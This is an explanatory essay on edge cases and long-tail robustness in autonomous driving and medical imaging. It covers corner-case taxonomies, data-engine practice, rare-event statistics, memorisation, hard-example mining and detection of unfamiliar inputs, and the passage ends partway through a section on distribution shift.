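# Edge cases and model robustness in autonomous driving and medical imaging

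## What edge cases are and how they become training data

Edge cases are rare or unusual situations in which a trained model is likely to fail, and companies that build driving or diagnostic software work hard to find them and turn them into training data. One pedestrian detector mistook a photograph of a person on a car's advertising banner for a real person in traffic. In medicine, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about scans may give the same wrong answer each time, which *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) calls stable wrongness. Anyone who treats consistency as a sign of reliability will miss the error.

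Both failures are *exceptions*, the widest term in this field, which covers cases that a system does not handle as its makers intended or has low confidence in handling. *Edge case* and *corner case* are narrower terms. Many engineers use them interchangeably, but some distinguish them. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) adopts the safety engineer Philip Koopman's distinction, in which an edge case needs specific attention at design time (a sensor value out of bounds, say), while a corner case arises when several ordinary conditions coincide. The *long tail* is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system encounters.

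A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions its makers built it for, such as roads, weather and speeds for a car, or patients, scanners and views for a diagnostic tool. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single input unlike anything in the training data. A *slice*, or subgroup, is a set of cases that share a property, such as cyclists at night. An average can hide poor performance on a slice. If cyclists at night make up 1% of a test set, missing half of them lowers a detector's overall score by only half a percentage point. Researchers call this *hidden stratification* when nobody has labelled the slice. It often occurs with a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being its cause and fails when that association no longer holds. One example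 is a chest drain, which indicates a collapsed lung that has already been treated.

### Four reasons why a case is an exception

A system can fail on a case because the case is rare, hard even for people, or unlike the training data, or because the system's own rules conflict. These causes often occur together, but examples show that they are separate problems and that more data will not solve all of them.

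Rarity alone does little harm. Rösch and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Hardly any dataset contains such a path, but predicting it matters little if the car is still far away. Common things can also be hard. Tesla's engineers had to search for more pictures of stop signs, and *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that they found tens of thousands of new examples. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, which are a daily sight in American cities. When a model fails on something rare, the remedy is mostly to search for more examples, since they already exist somewhere.

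Searching helps less with a blind bend, because a training set may hold thousands of them without showing what is behind the wall on this one. Rösch and colleagues describe a driver who met an oncoming car cutting the corner on such a bend and got round safely only because he knew the place and had slowed down beforehand. An autonomous car has to slow down too, just as it should near parked cars from which a child may step out. In radiology, the counterpart is a faint shadow that two specialists read differently. Another view or another test adds information, while more examples of similar shadows may not. Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to difficulty for models, as the person on the banner shows. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) note in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that models make errors that look nonsensical to a human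 observer.

Whether something is unfamiliar to a model depends on what data its developers collected. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines corner cases by how thinly the training data covers them. It notes that an earlier scheme classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that can take over driving from a person work only in jams. The natural remedy for thin coverage is to add data from the road or from simulation. Until that data is available, the manufacturer can restrict the conditions in which the system operates.

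Rule conflicts are different again. Rösch and colleagues give the case of an automated vehicle stuck behind a parked ambulance on a street with a solid centre line. The car may recognise every object correctly and still be unable to move, because passing means crossing a line that it must not cross. Ten thousand more pictures of ambulances would leave a planner with a fixed rule exactly where it was. Engineers have to change which rule gives way, or let a person authorise the manoeuvre. (A planner trained wholly on human driving might pick up the exception from examples, so the boundary with the data problems is not sharp.)

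### Taxonomies and a formal definition

Researchers have also sorted corner cases by where they arise. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) uses five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. Later work widened the pixel level into a sensor layer that covers lidar (laser ranging) and radar as well as cameras.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
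| Sensor | Broken hardware, or physical interference with the signal | An overexposed camera image |
| Domain | The appearance of the whole scene | Fog, or an unfamiliar city |
| Object | A thing the model has not met | A strange animal in front of the car |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A bicycle on the front rack of a bus |
| Scenario | Movement or behaviour over time | A pedestrian entering a building who suddenly runs into the road |

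Another layer covers faults that start in the model or its preparation, such as wrong labels, an unsuitable architecture, or a specification that does not match where the model is used. The scheme also fits medical images fairly well (a blurred exposure, a new scanner, an unfamiliar implant, an organ on the wrong side), though the scenario level would need a series of scans. It does not cover whether a given model fails on a given case, or whether the failure matters.

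*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) had put the second point into its definition, which asks for an unpredictable "relevant object/class in relevant location". The word "relevant" does much of the work there, and the definition by *expected relevance-weighted loss* tries to turn it into a number. An input *x* is a corner case if

$$\min_{\hat y}\int w(x,y,c)\,\ell(y,\hat y)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy \;>\; \tau$$

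Here *y* is the true answer and *ŷ* is the system's answer. The loss ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*) measures how wrong the system's answer is, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each possible truth given the input. The weight *w* is how much the case matters given the context *c* of the task, such as an object's distance. The integral averages the weighted loss over the possible truths, and becomes a sum when the system chooses among classes. The minimum picks the answer with the smallest average, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

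The weight can determine whether an input is a corner case, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a dark shape has a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, and any wrong answer has a loss of 1 before weighting. Far from the car, both kinds of error get weight 1, so the best answer is "no pedestrian", with an expected loss of 0.1. Close to the car, a missed pedestrian gets weight 10, which raises the expected loss of "no pedestrian" to 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. The best answer is now "pedestrian", with an expected loss of 0.9. If τ is 0.5, the near shape is a corner case and the far one is not, though the model is equally unsure of both.

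Schmidt and colleagues object that the relevance weights are ambiguous and that the score depends on the model. They seem right about the weights. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate relevance for systems that label each pixel of a road scene in *What Does Really Count?*, but someone still has to decide what relevance means for the task. Dependence on the model looks less like a fault, since whether a system fails on an input depends on the system.

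A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*). At run time the model itself has to estimate them, so a model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer will produce a low score. With labelled test data, one can instead compute the weighted loss of the model's actual answer. The formula is therefore more reliable for sorting known failures than for catching new ones.

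A weight that works well for ranking cases does not necessarily work well for training. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compared chest X-ray models trained on a weighted loss with models trained without weights, whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. The weighted models did worse, which the paper attributes to suppressed learning.

### The data engine

The *data engine*, or data flywheel, is the repeated cycle of finding failures, collecting similar cases, labelling them, retraining, testing and releasing. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, lists versions of it at Tesla, Aurora, Momenta and Rivian, among others. Most public information about these cycles comes from the companies themselves or from people retelling their talks.

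The cycle starts with a trigger, a signal that a stretch of driving should be reviewed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model called the Critic, which automatically flags poor driving by Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds feedback from riders and communities as another source of these signals. Tesla has used "shadow mode", in which a network makes predictions during a drive without controlling the car. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, says that Tesla logs the network's mistakes and builds training sets from them. By 2021, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla had 221 hand-written triggers running on its fleet.

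The next step is to diagnose the failure. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) gives the clearest example, a pedestrian mostly hidden between two parked cars. Either the perception software failed to detect the person, or it detected them and the prediction software misjudged what they would do next. The two errors need different data. Public accounts give little detail about this step, although a wrong diagnosis misdirects all the work that follows. If engineers mistake a rule conflict for a perception error, they will label many images without fixing the problem.

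One example is rarely enough to retrain on, so developers look for more like it. This is *hard-example mining*: choosing training cases on which the present model does badly or is uncertain. Motional's engineers query their stored driving logs, for instance for jaywalkers close to the vehicle whose movements the system predicted poorly. The patent by Karpathy (2025), *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, which Tesla filed in 2019, describes a way to search the world instead of the archive:

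1. Engineers gather a small set of positive and negative examples, perhaps a hundred or a thousand, of something the network handles badly, such as a tunnel exit.
2. They train a small "trigger classifier" on them. It works from the output of an intermediate layer of the network already in the car, often the second to last, and so needs little computing power of its own.
3. They send it to the fleet over the air, leaving the driving software alone.
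4. Each car scores what its cameras see and uploads images above a threshold, along with details such as location, speed and time of day. Filters keep the volume down, for example by collecting at most once every 30 minutes.

The patent describes a design and gives no results to support its claim that the new model will detect tunnel exits better. Reusing the network's own features is also a weakness, because if the network has learned to ignore the difference between two things, a small classifier on top of it will probably struggle to tell them apart too.

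Labelling can be manual or automatic. At Motional, a missed pedestrian goes to human annotators, while for a bad prediction a slower, more accurate perception system in the cloud can produce the training data. Waymo says it uses automatic labellers and, for poor driving, generates a better manoeuvre to train on. Developers then usually retrain on the old dataset with the new cases added. In the patent's example, the tunnel exits are added to a training set that covers many other uses, because a network trained on tunnel exits alone could lose much of what it had learned.

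A *regression test* checks for that loss. Motional says it redeploys a model only if simulation and modelling show improvement on both a dedicated pedestrian set and the whole dataset. Personal notes on a Tesla talk, *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (2020), describe a growing collection of tests for each task, with Tesla searching for more images as long as any test fails. The notes mention accuracy rising from about 40% to 99%, but that figure is second-hand, and the test set was growing along with the training set, so the two percentages may not be comparable. Teslarati reports that Tesla also re-enacts events from customers' cars on closed tracks. Waymo puts most weight on closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does. In a replay of recorded data, the traffic stays the same even if the car brakes early.

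Release is the last step. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software updates or expands to new areas or new vehicles.

These accounts describe plausible engineering and agree well with one another, but neither Waymo nor Motional gives failure rates before and after a particular fix, and both have reasons to present the cycle favourably. Jones (2025) noted in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo's 2025 post followed deadly incidents involving pets. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) covered Waymo's later post alongside a Waymo executive's criticism of competitors' designs. Outsiders can more easily examine research versions of the cycle, such as *AIDE* (Liang et al., 2024), an automatic data engine for object detection.

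This cycle is slower for diagnostic software, for three reasons. A robotaxi company owns its cars and their logs, but scans are held by separate hospitals under privacy rules, so the software's maker may never see the ones it got wrong. Errors also take longer to discover. A car's later sensor readings usually show within seconds whether the shape between the parked cars was a person, while a missed tumour may surface a year later at a different hospital. A radiologist's agreement with the software at the time is weak evidence, since both may have overlooked the tumour. Finally, a manufacturer generally cannot release a retrained model whenever it likes, because regulators authorise a medical device in a particular form and a significant change may need a new review.

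### Handling an exception, repairing it, and transfer

None of this helps a car that is already facing an edge case, or a patient who is being examined now. At run time, a system can use *abstention*, which means it declines to decide and passes the case to a person or a safe default. For a diagnostic tool, the person is normally a radiologist. A driverless car can ask for *remote assistance*, which is advice from a person elsewhere, or it can stop, which is safe at a kerb but less safe on a motorway. Waymo also describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It also describes a vision-language model that can prompt the car to turn round or take another route when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the lane looks clear.

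Abstention works only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Evaluators measure this by coverage, the share of cases in which the model does not abstain, and selective risk, the error rate in those cases. Asking the model several times and abstaining if its answers differ misses errors that it repeats consistently. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* instead removes or corrupts the image and measures how the model's support for its answer changes. If that support hardly changes, the model probably did not base its answer on the image.

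A car that stops safely in front of a strange obstacle has handled the exception, but its model changes only if someone records the event and feeds it into the data engine. Otherwise, the car will stop there again tomorrow. A company can learn a great deal even from an accident that its car handled very badly.

When the model does change, it can improve in two ways. A *local repair* is improvement on new examples of the failure that the developers targeted. For example, after the pedestrian cycle, the car detects other half-hidden pedestrians it would have missed before. *Transfer* is improvement on failures, places or populations that nobody targeted, such as cyclists coming out from behind a van, or pedestrians in a city that supplied no training data. In medical imaging, a model shows local repair if it now finds collapsed lungs in untreated patients at the site that sent the new scans,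 and transfer if it also does better at other sites or on other diseases.

The developers' accounts mostly describe local repair. Motional's second test, on the whole dataset, guards against obvious harm elsewhere. But that dataset comes from the company's own fleet and the result is an average, so a small gain could occur with no transfer at all, or even while performance on one slice of the data got worse. Waymo makes the larger claim that the cycle lets it "systematically address the long tail". If repairs stay local, Waymo needs at least one turn of the cycle for every kind of failure in that tail, including kinds it has not seen yet, so the work required depends heavily on how many kinds there are.

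## What statistics and learning theory predict

A cancer detector's average sensitivity, the share of all cancers that it finds, can hide poor performance on a rare subtype. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the common cancers, which make up 98% of cases, but only 40% of a subtype that makes up the other 2%. Its average sensitivity is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%, and a hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect a problem with the subtype.

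Improvement on the subtype is also hard to see in the average. If retraining raises sensitivity on the subtype to 95%, the average rises by 1.1 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on a test set of 1,000 cancers. If sensitivity on the common cancers falls to 93.9% at the same time, the average does not change. Out of 10,000 cancers, the model then finds 110 more of the subtype and 110 fewer of the others. Testers therefore have to measure sensitivity on the subtype separately. But 1,000 cancers include only about 20 of this subtype, and with 20 cases a measured sensitivity of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 20% to 60%.

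### Collecting rare events and proving a repair

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and an event happens once in 5 million miles. The fleet meets the event about once every two and a half weeks, so it needs 2,500 weeks, or about 48 years, to gather 1,000 examples. A bigger fleet would shorten this, but better triggers would not, because they only pick out events that the fleet has already recorded. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports that more than 8 million vehicles upload data daily to Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. If each of those drove 20 miles a day, they would meet the event 32 times a day and reach 1,000 examples in about a month, provided that the cars recognised it and uploaded the right few seconds.

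Showing that a repair worked takes more driving. If events happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* miles without an event, the rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is now below one in 5 million miles therefore takes 15 million event-free miles, or seven and a half weeks for the fleet above. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 24 million miles. A real but modest repair will often fail this test, since even if it halves the true rate to one in 10 million miles, the chance of 15 million event-free miles is only 22%.

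The required test distances become impractical for the worst accidents. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considered a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles. He advised testing for three to ten times that distance and chose a billion miles, which he estimated as about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Strictly speaking, each software change restarts the count, because the earlier miles were driven with the old version.

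Hospitals face the same problem, measured in patients instead of miles. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers of the subtype that makes up 2% of cases, testers need 300 such cancers without a miss. Finding those 300 takes 15,000 cancers of all types, which requires three million screening examinations if screening finds five cancers per thousand people.

### How many new kinds are still to come

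These calculations cover failures that are already known, but a developer also needs to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind nobody has logged. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the *Good-Turing estimate* for this sort of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a log holds *N* exceptions, and *N*₁ of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next exception is of a new kind is about *N*₁/*N*. If 1,200 of 10,000 logged exceptions are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 12%.

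Of the 10,000 exceptions in the log, 1,200 are the only one of their kind. Each of those would have looked new to someone who had logged the other 9,999. The next exception is in much the same position relative to the log, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 12%.

The estimate is useful here because it doesn't require guessing how many kinds of exception exist. It assumes that the next exceptions will come from the same mix as the logged ones, so it fails when a robotaxi company enters a snowy city or a hospital buys a different scanner. Retraining the model also changes the mix. The result also depends on who sorts the log, because an engineer who files "cyclist at night" and "cyclist at night in rain" separately will count more singletons than one who files them together.

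In Koopman's heavy-tail argument, the benefit of testing depends on how many kinds of unsafe surprise there are. In his 2018 slides, he assumes a car that has an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer that tests it for a billion miles and fixes every problem it finds. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developer sees each about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each happening once in 100 billion miles, the developer sees only 1% of them. Fixing those improves the car from one surprise per 1.00 million miles to one per 1.01 million.

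The two cars start with the same failure rate, but about 99% of the surprises logged by the car with 100,000 kinds would be singletons (the only one of their kind in the log), compared with hardly any for the car with 100 kinds. A developer can therefore use the Good-Turing estimate to find out fairly early whether fixing cases one by one could work.

Many new kinds of edge case are combinations of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign post with a road worker holding the same sign on a loose pole. In the first scene the car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both scenes. He thinks companies have already conceded that they cannot catch every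 edge case, since they rely on remote assistants.

The argument assumes that each fix removes a single kind of surprise. Mobileye replies that many failures are reproducible and share a weakness, such as poor detection of small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Its Meteor software is meant to propose a possible cause for a failure, search the archive for other scenes that should trigger it, and select training examples only if the proposed cause holds up. Mobileye leaves aside "black swans", the practically unrepeatable combinations. Koopman's blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) had already granted that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues instead that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all.

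This table extends Koopman's example to show how much shared causes could matter. In the last row, half of the 100,000 kinds come from 25 causes, and fixing a cause removes all 2,000 kinds that depend on it. Every row assumes that the fixes work and break nothing else.

| Kinds of surprise | What a billion test miles reveal | Miles per surprise after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 100, each with its own cause | All of them, about ten times each | No surprises left |
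| 100,000, each with its own cause | About 1,000 kinds | 1.01 million |
| 100,000, half of them from 25 shared causes | About 1,000 kinds, including some 20 from each shared cause | 2.02 million |

In the last case, the fixes remove nearly 50,000 kinds of failure that the car has never met, so it drives twice as far between surprises. But another billion miles of the same work would increase that distance by only about 1%, because the remaining failures have unrelated causes. A company in this position would progress rapidly and then stall, and could badly misjudge its prospects by extrapolating from the early months. How many real failures share a cause has to be measured, and Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the answer, publishes no figures on it.

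### How rarity weakens the training signal

Having collected the rare cases, a developer still has to get a model to learn from them. Training software computes a *gradient* for each example, which is the change to the network's parameters that would most improve its answer on that example, and averages the gradients over a batch. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, ask what happens when safety-critical events make up only a small fraction *p* of the data. They assume that the gradients of ordinary examples average out to zero, and compare two estimates of the gradient. One uses every example, and the other counts only the critical ones and treats the rest as zeros. Both are right on average. If ordinary and critical examples have gradients of about the same size, however, their variances (how far the estimates scatter from batch to batch) satisfy

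$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

With one critical event per million examples, the variance is at least a million times greater, and the typical error a thousand times greater. Each ordinary example pushes the parameters slightly in some direction. These pushes cancel out over the long run but not within any one batch, and the remainder can outweigh the effect of the one critical example. Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. They say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/*p*, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/*p*.

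They also hold that the shape of the tail is not essential to the problem. This is consistent with Koopman's view, because he counts kinds of failure while they measure how little of the data is informative. A single kind of failure is enough to cause the curse of rarity if it is rare enough.

The theorem's two assumptions fit different stages of training. Gradients from ordinary cases average out to zero once the model has mastered those cases, whereas Liu and Feng expect gradients to be equal in size mainly at the beginning, when the parameters are still random. They say neither condition has to hold strictly. Still, a model that has fully mastered ordinary driving might produce tiny gradients there, leaving little noise to obscure the gradients from rare cases.

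*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a reason why the noise may persist. Many road scenes have several correct responses, but the data records only the one the driver chose, so even a perfect model keeps receiving contradictory corrections. Scans on which radiologists disagree would presumably have the same effect. In the paper's toy network, the signal from a rare case grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. Learning a case of probability *p* then takes at least about 1/(*dp*²) steps, where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. A case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps. Without the noise it would need only ten times as many, because it turns up less often. The network has a single hidden layer, and the essay appeared on Mobileye's website alongside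 the announcement of Meteor, so the exact exponent deserves less trust than the general mechanism.

Both analyses support hard-example mining, since removing uninformative examples removes noise. Reinforcement learning on safety-critical moments uses the same idea, and reweighting subgroups also raises the share of the signal that comes from rare cases. But choosing the critical events is difficult. In an earlier version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) warn against training on crashes alone. A model also needs near misses, because it has to learn which actions avoid a crash as well as which cause one.

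### Memorising single examples

Some kinds of case appear in the training data exactly once. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows that a model must memorise such examples to reach the lowest possible error. A model *memorises* an example, in this sense, if it labels the example correctly after training with it but probably would not after training without it. In a dataset of *n* examples, a kind that appears once may account for about one in *n* future cases, and memorising its example then improves the model's answers on all of them. Other kinds are so rare that they will hardly ever return, and memorising their examples gains nothing. The model has to memorise both sorts because a single example is not enough to tell them apart.

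Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, with the *i*-th most common kind occurring in proportion to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are singletons. A model that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 points higher than the best achievable. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%. The Good-Turing estimate helps to explain that figure. If 17% of the examples are singletons, about 17% of future cases will be of kinds missing from the training data, and a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times out of ten.

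*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later studies supported the theory for images and text, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets. *SoK* (2023), another survey, points out that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare kind are statistically indistinguishable during training. A hospital that deletes every scan its model fits poorly may therefore remove the only example of an unusual presentation along with the labelling errors.

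Privacy protection similarly reduces accuracy. Feldman cites an image model that reached 92.8% accuracy on photographs of house numbers with ordinary training, but 82.7% with a method that limits how much the model can depend on any one example. His theory predicts that accuracy drops most for less common subgroups. This is a problem for hospitals, because patients with rare diseases need both privacy and an accurate model.

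Feldman's model assumes that for many kinds of example, a learner cannot work out the label from other kinds. Repairing an error by memorising one of these examples therefore helps only with others of the same kind. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends his work and suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. If that holds for road scenes, it would ease Koopman's problem with combinations of ordinary things, though it would help less with an object whose features are entirely new.

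### When hard examples help

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that training on only the hardest examples helps when there is plenty of data to begin with. They analysed a linear classifier that learns from labels supplied by another classifier. Hard examples lie close to the boundary between the classes, and easy ones lie far from it. Keeping only the hardest examples gave better results than a random selection of the same size when the original dataset was large, but worse results when it was small. With a small dataset, keeping the easiest examples was the better strategy, because a model must use them to locate the boundary roughly before hard examples are much use for refining it. The same reversal appeared when the researchers trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes.

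A developer that adds a few hundred edge cases to a network trained on millions of scenes probably has enough data to benefit from them. In one of the experiments, a network already trained on a large image collection needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match its performance with the whole set. A hospital group that trains a new classifier on 200 scans of a rare disease has far less data, and would probably do better to start with typical scans.

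The selection also depends on how well the developer can measure difficulty. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a preliminary model and varied how far its boundary was tilted from the true one. With a tilt of 10 degrees and a very large dataset, discarding more than 76% of the data brought no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit fell to 54%. A data engine is prone to this problem because it often picks hard cases with the same model that is failing on them. In a reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that most methods of this kind do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less. Sorscher and colleagues also found that every ranking method they tested on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, worsened the imbalance between classes, and they had to correct for it. Their main measure was average accuracy, so the results don't show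 what happens to the rarest cases.

Searching for hard cases can also fail by selecting examples that the model never learns. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied *active learning*, in which the model helps choose which examples people label next, on the task of answering questions about pictures. They tried eight selection methods with five models on four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse. The models never learned 25% to 30% of the available examples, and the methods chose these first because the models were uncertain about them. The models remained uncertain after training, so the methods kept choosing similar examples.

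The researchers then removed the half of the pool with the lowest learnability scores, which consisted mainly of these examples. After that, active learning matched the accuracy of random choice with a half to a third as many labels. A developer cannot copy this step directly, because the researchers identified the unlearnable examples by first training on the entire labelled pool. The lesson for a data engine is to check whether a modest batch of new examples improves the model on fresh cases of the same failure before paying for a large batch.

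Karamcheti and colleagues also inspected 100 unlearnable examples from each of two datasets and could sort all of them into a few groups. In one dataset, the questions required either reading text in the picture or outside knowledge. In the other, they were ambiguous or needed several steps of reasoning. This gives some support to Mobileye's claim that many hard cases come from few causes, but here more labels did not remove the causes. The models of 2021 could not read text in pictures, which vision-language models now do routinely, so whether an example is unlearnable depends as much on the model as on the example. An ambiguous question, however, stays ambiguous for any model, just as no camera can see an oncoming car hidden by a blind bend.

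### The prediction for transfer

If these arguments are right, training on one kind of rare case should improve performance on other cases that fail for the same reason, but do little for cases that are merely as rare. Suppose a car misses half-hidden pedestrians because its network relies too heavily on visible legs. Training it on more examples of such pedestrians should also help it detect people behind hedges or pushing wheelchairs, including in cities that supplied no data. It should help little with overturned lorries, even if these are equally rare. Similarly, a chest X-ray model that learns to detect collapsed lungs without relying on the chest drain should detect them better at other hospitals where it had used that shortcut, but should not get better at detecting an equally rare tumour.

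An experiment can test this by holding out two sets of equally rare failures, one that shares the diagnosed cause and one that does not, and measuring performance on both before and after the repair. Researchers have to assign failures to the sets before retraining, since otherwise they could attribute any improvement to a shared cause. If only the set with the shared cause improves, the prediction holds. If both improve equally, that suggests a general benefit from something like longer training or more varied data. If neither improves, either the repair was local or the engineers misdiagnosed the failure.

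## How well methods find exceptions and explain them

To predict whether a repair will transfer, developers need to know which failures share a cause. They first have to find the cases where a model fails or is likely to fail, then work out what groups of those cases have in common. Most methods for finding these cases have to work while the system is in use, before anyone knows the right answer. Methods for grouping failures usually run later and need labelled cases.

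### Flagging a single case

The simplest warning sign is a model's uncertainty about its answer. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and developers can flag a case if the highest probability is low. Some networks that label each pixel of a road scene estimate uncertainty separately. For each pixel, they output one positive number per class, which is larger when there is more evidence for that class. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of these numbers, so with 20 classes it is 0.05 if the sum is 400 and 0.8 if the sum is 25. Both methods can easily miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

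A distance score ignores the network's answer and measures how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing raw pixels would not work, because moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. Schmidt and colleagues, who define corner cases by how thinly the training data covers them, compare features instead:

1. They run every training image through the network's encoder, the layers that turn an image into features, and average each feature over the whole image. This leaves one list of numbers per image.
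2. They do the same for a new image *x*, which gives the list *z*.
3. They find the training image whose list is the 50th closest to *z*, call that list *z*<sub>(50)</sub>, and compute

$$s(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(50)} \rVert^2$$

4. They flag the image if *s* falls below a threshold.

A new image whose 50th closest training image is at a distance of 2 scores −4, and one whose 50th closest is at a distance of 5 scores −25. A threshold of −10 flags only the second. Because the score uses the 50th closest training image instead of the closest, a new image still counts as unusual when only one or two training images resemble it.

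The score is a practical version of a stricter definition, under which an image and its label form a corner case if their joint probability under the training data is close to zero. Schmidt and colleagues separate new objects in an otherwise familiar scene from changes to the whole image, such as fog or a different camera. Under their definition, a case stops being a corner case once the training set covers it, even if the model has learned nothing from the new examples. They also leave out dangers that a single image cannot show. They fault an earlier definition for depending on the model, but their own score also depends on one. Like Tesla's trigger classifier, the score will probably miss differences that the network has learned to ignore.

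Schmidt and colleagues trained two networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes without bad weather. They tested whether various scores could separate Cityscapes images from those of other datasets. The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one (guessing would give 50%).

| Unfamiliar images | Distance score | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
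|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| A2D2, another driving dataset | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 98.9% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 85.1% | 50.2% | 66.0% |

Average uncertainty was often worse than guessing. In about nine comparisons out of ten, U3HS was less uncertain about the Indian road than about the familiar one. Schmidt and colleagues explain that both networks estimate uncertainty to pick out small unknown objects, and that averaging it over all pixels discards its spatial pattern.

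The figures above 99% are less impressive than they look. The two lowest results for the distance score come from the two sets that reuse Cityscapes images and therefore share its camera. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that camera differences explain the lower figure for rain, so the score may partly measure differences between cameras. They also chose A2D2 as an example of a minor shift, but the score separated it almost perfectly. A car that requested help with every such image would do so constantly, no matter how well its network performed.

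In fog, at least, the model did worse as the images became more unusual. A closely related score reached an AUROC of only 68% in the lightest of three artificial fogs, but 98.5% in the densest. Prior2Former's overlap with the correct labels fell from 75.8% in the lightest fog to 68.5% in the densest. The score mostly missed fog that did little damage, which is encouraging, but three settings of one fog simulator are limited evidence.

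Finding a small object on the road requires a score for each pixel. On Lost and Found, a benchmark of road scenes with unexpected obstacles, Prior2Former wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, and U3HS flagged 26%. Both rates are too high for a car to brake every time a patch is flagged. When Schmidt and colleagues added light fog to the same scenes, the false alarm rate rose to 45% for U3HS but barely changed for Prior2Former. Unusual weather can therefore make an unusual object much harder to detect, but this depends on the network.

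### Changes in the mix of cases

A detector that scores cases one at a time can miss a shift in which every case looks normal. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) showed this on handwritten digits with ODIN, a widely used detector that relies on a classifier's confidence. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar digits, ODIN flagged 80% of fives when the classifier had been trained without them. When the training data included fives and the new data contained only fives, it flagged 4%, about the rate of false alarms. The only unusual thing about the new data was the absence of other digits, since each five was ordinary. The same thing happens if developers validate a diagnostic model on adults of all ages and a hospital then uses it mainly on the elderly.

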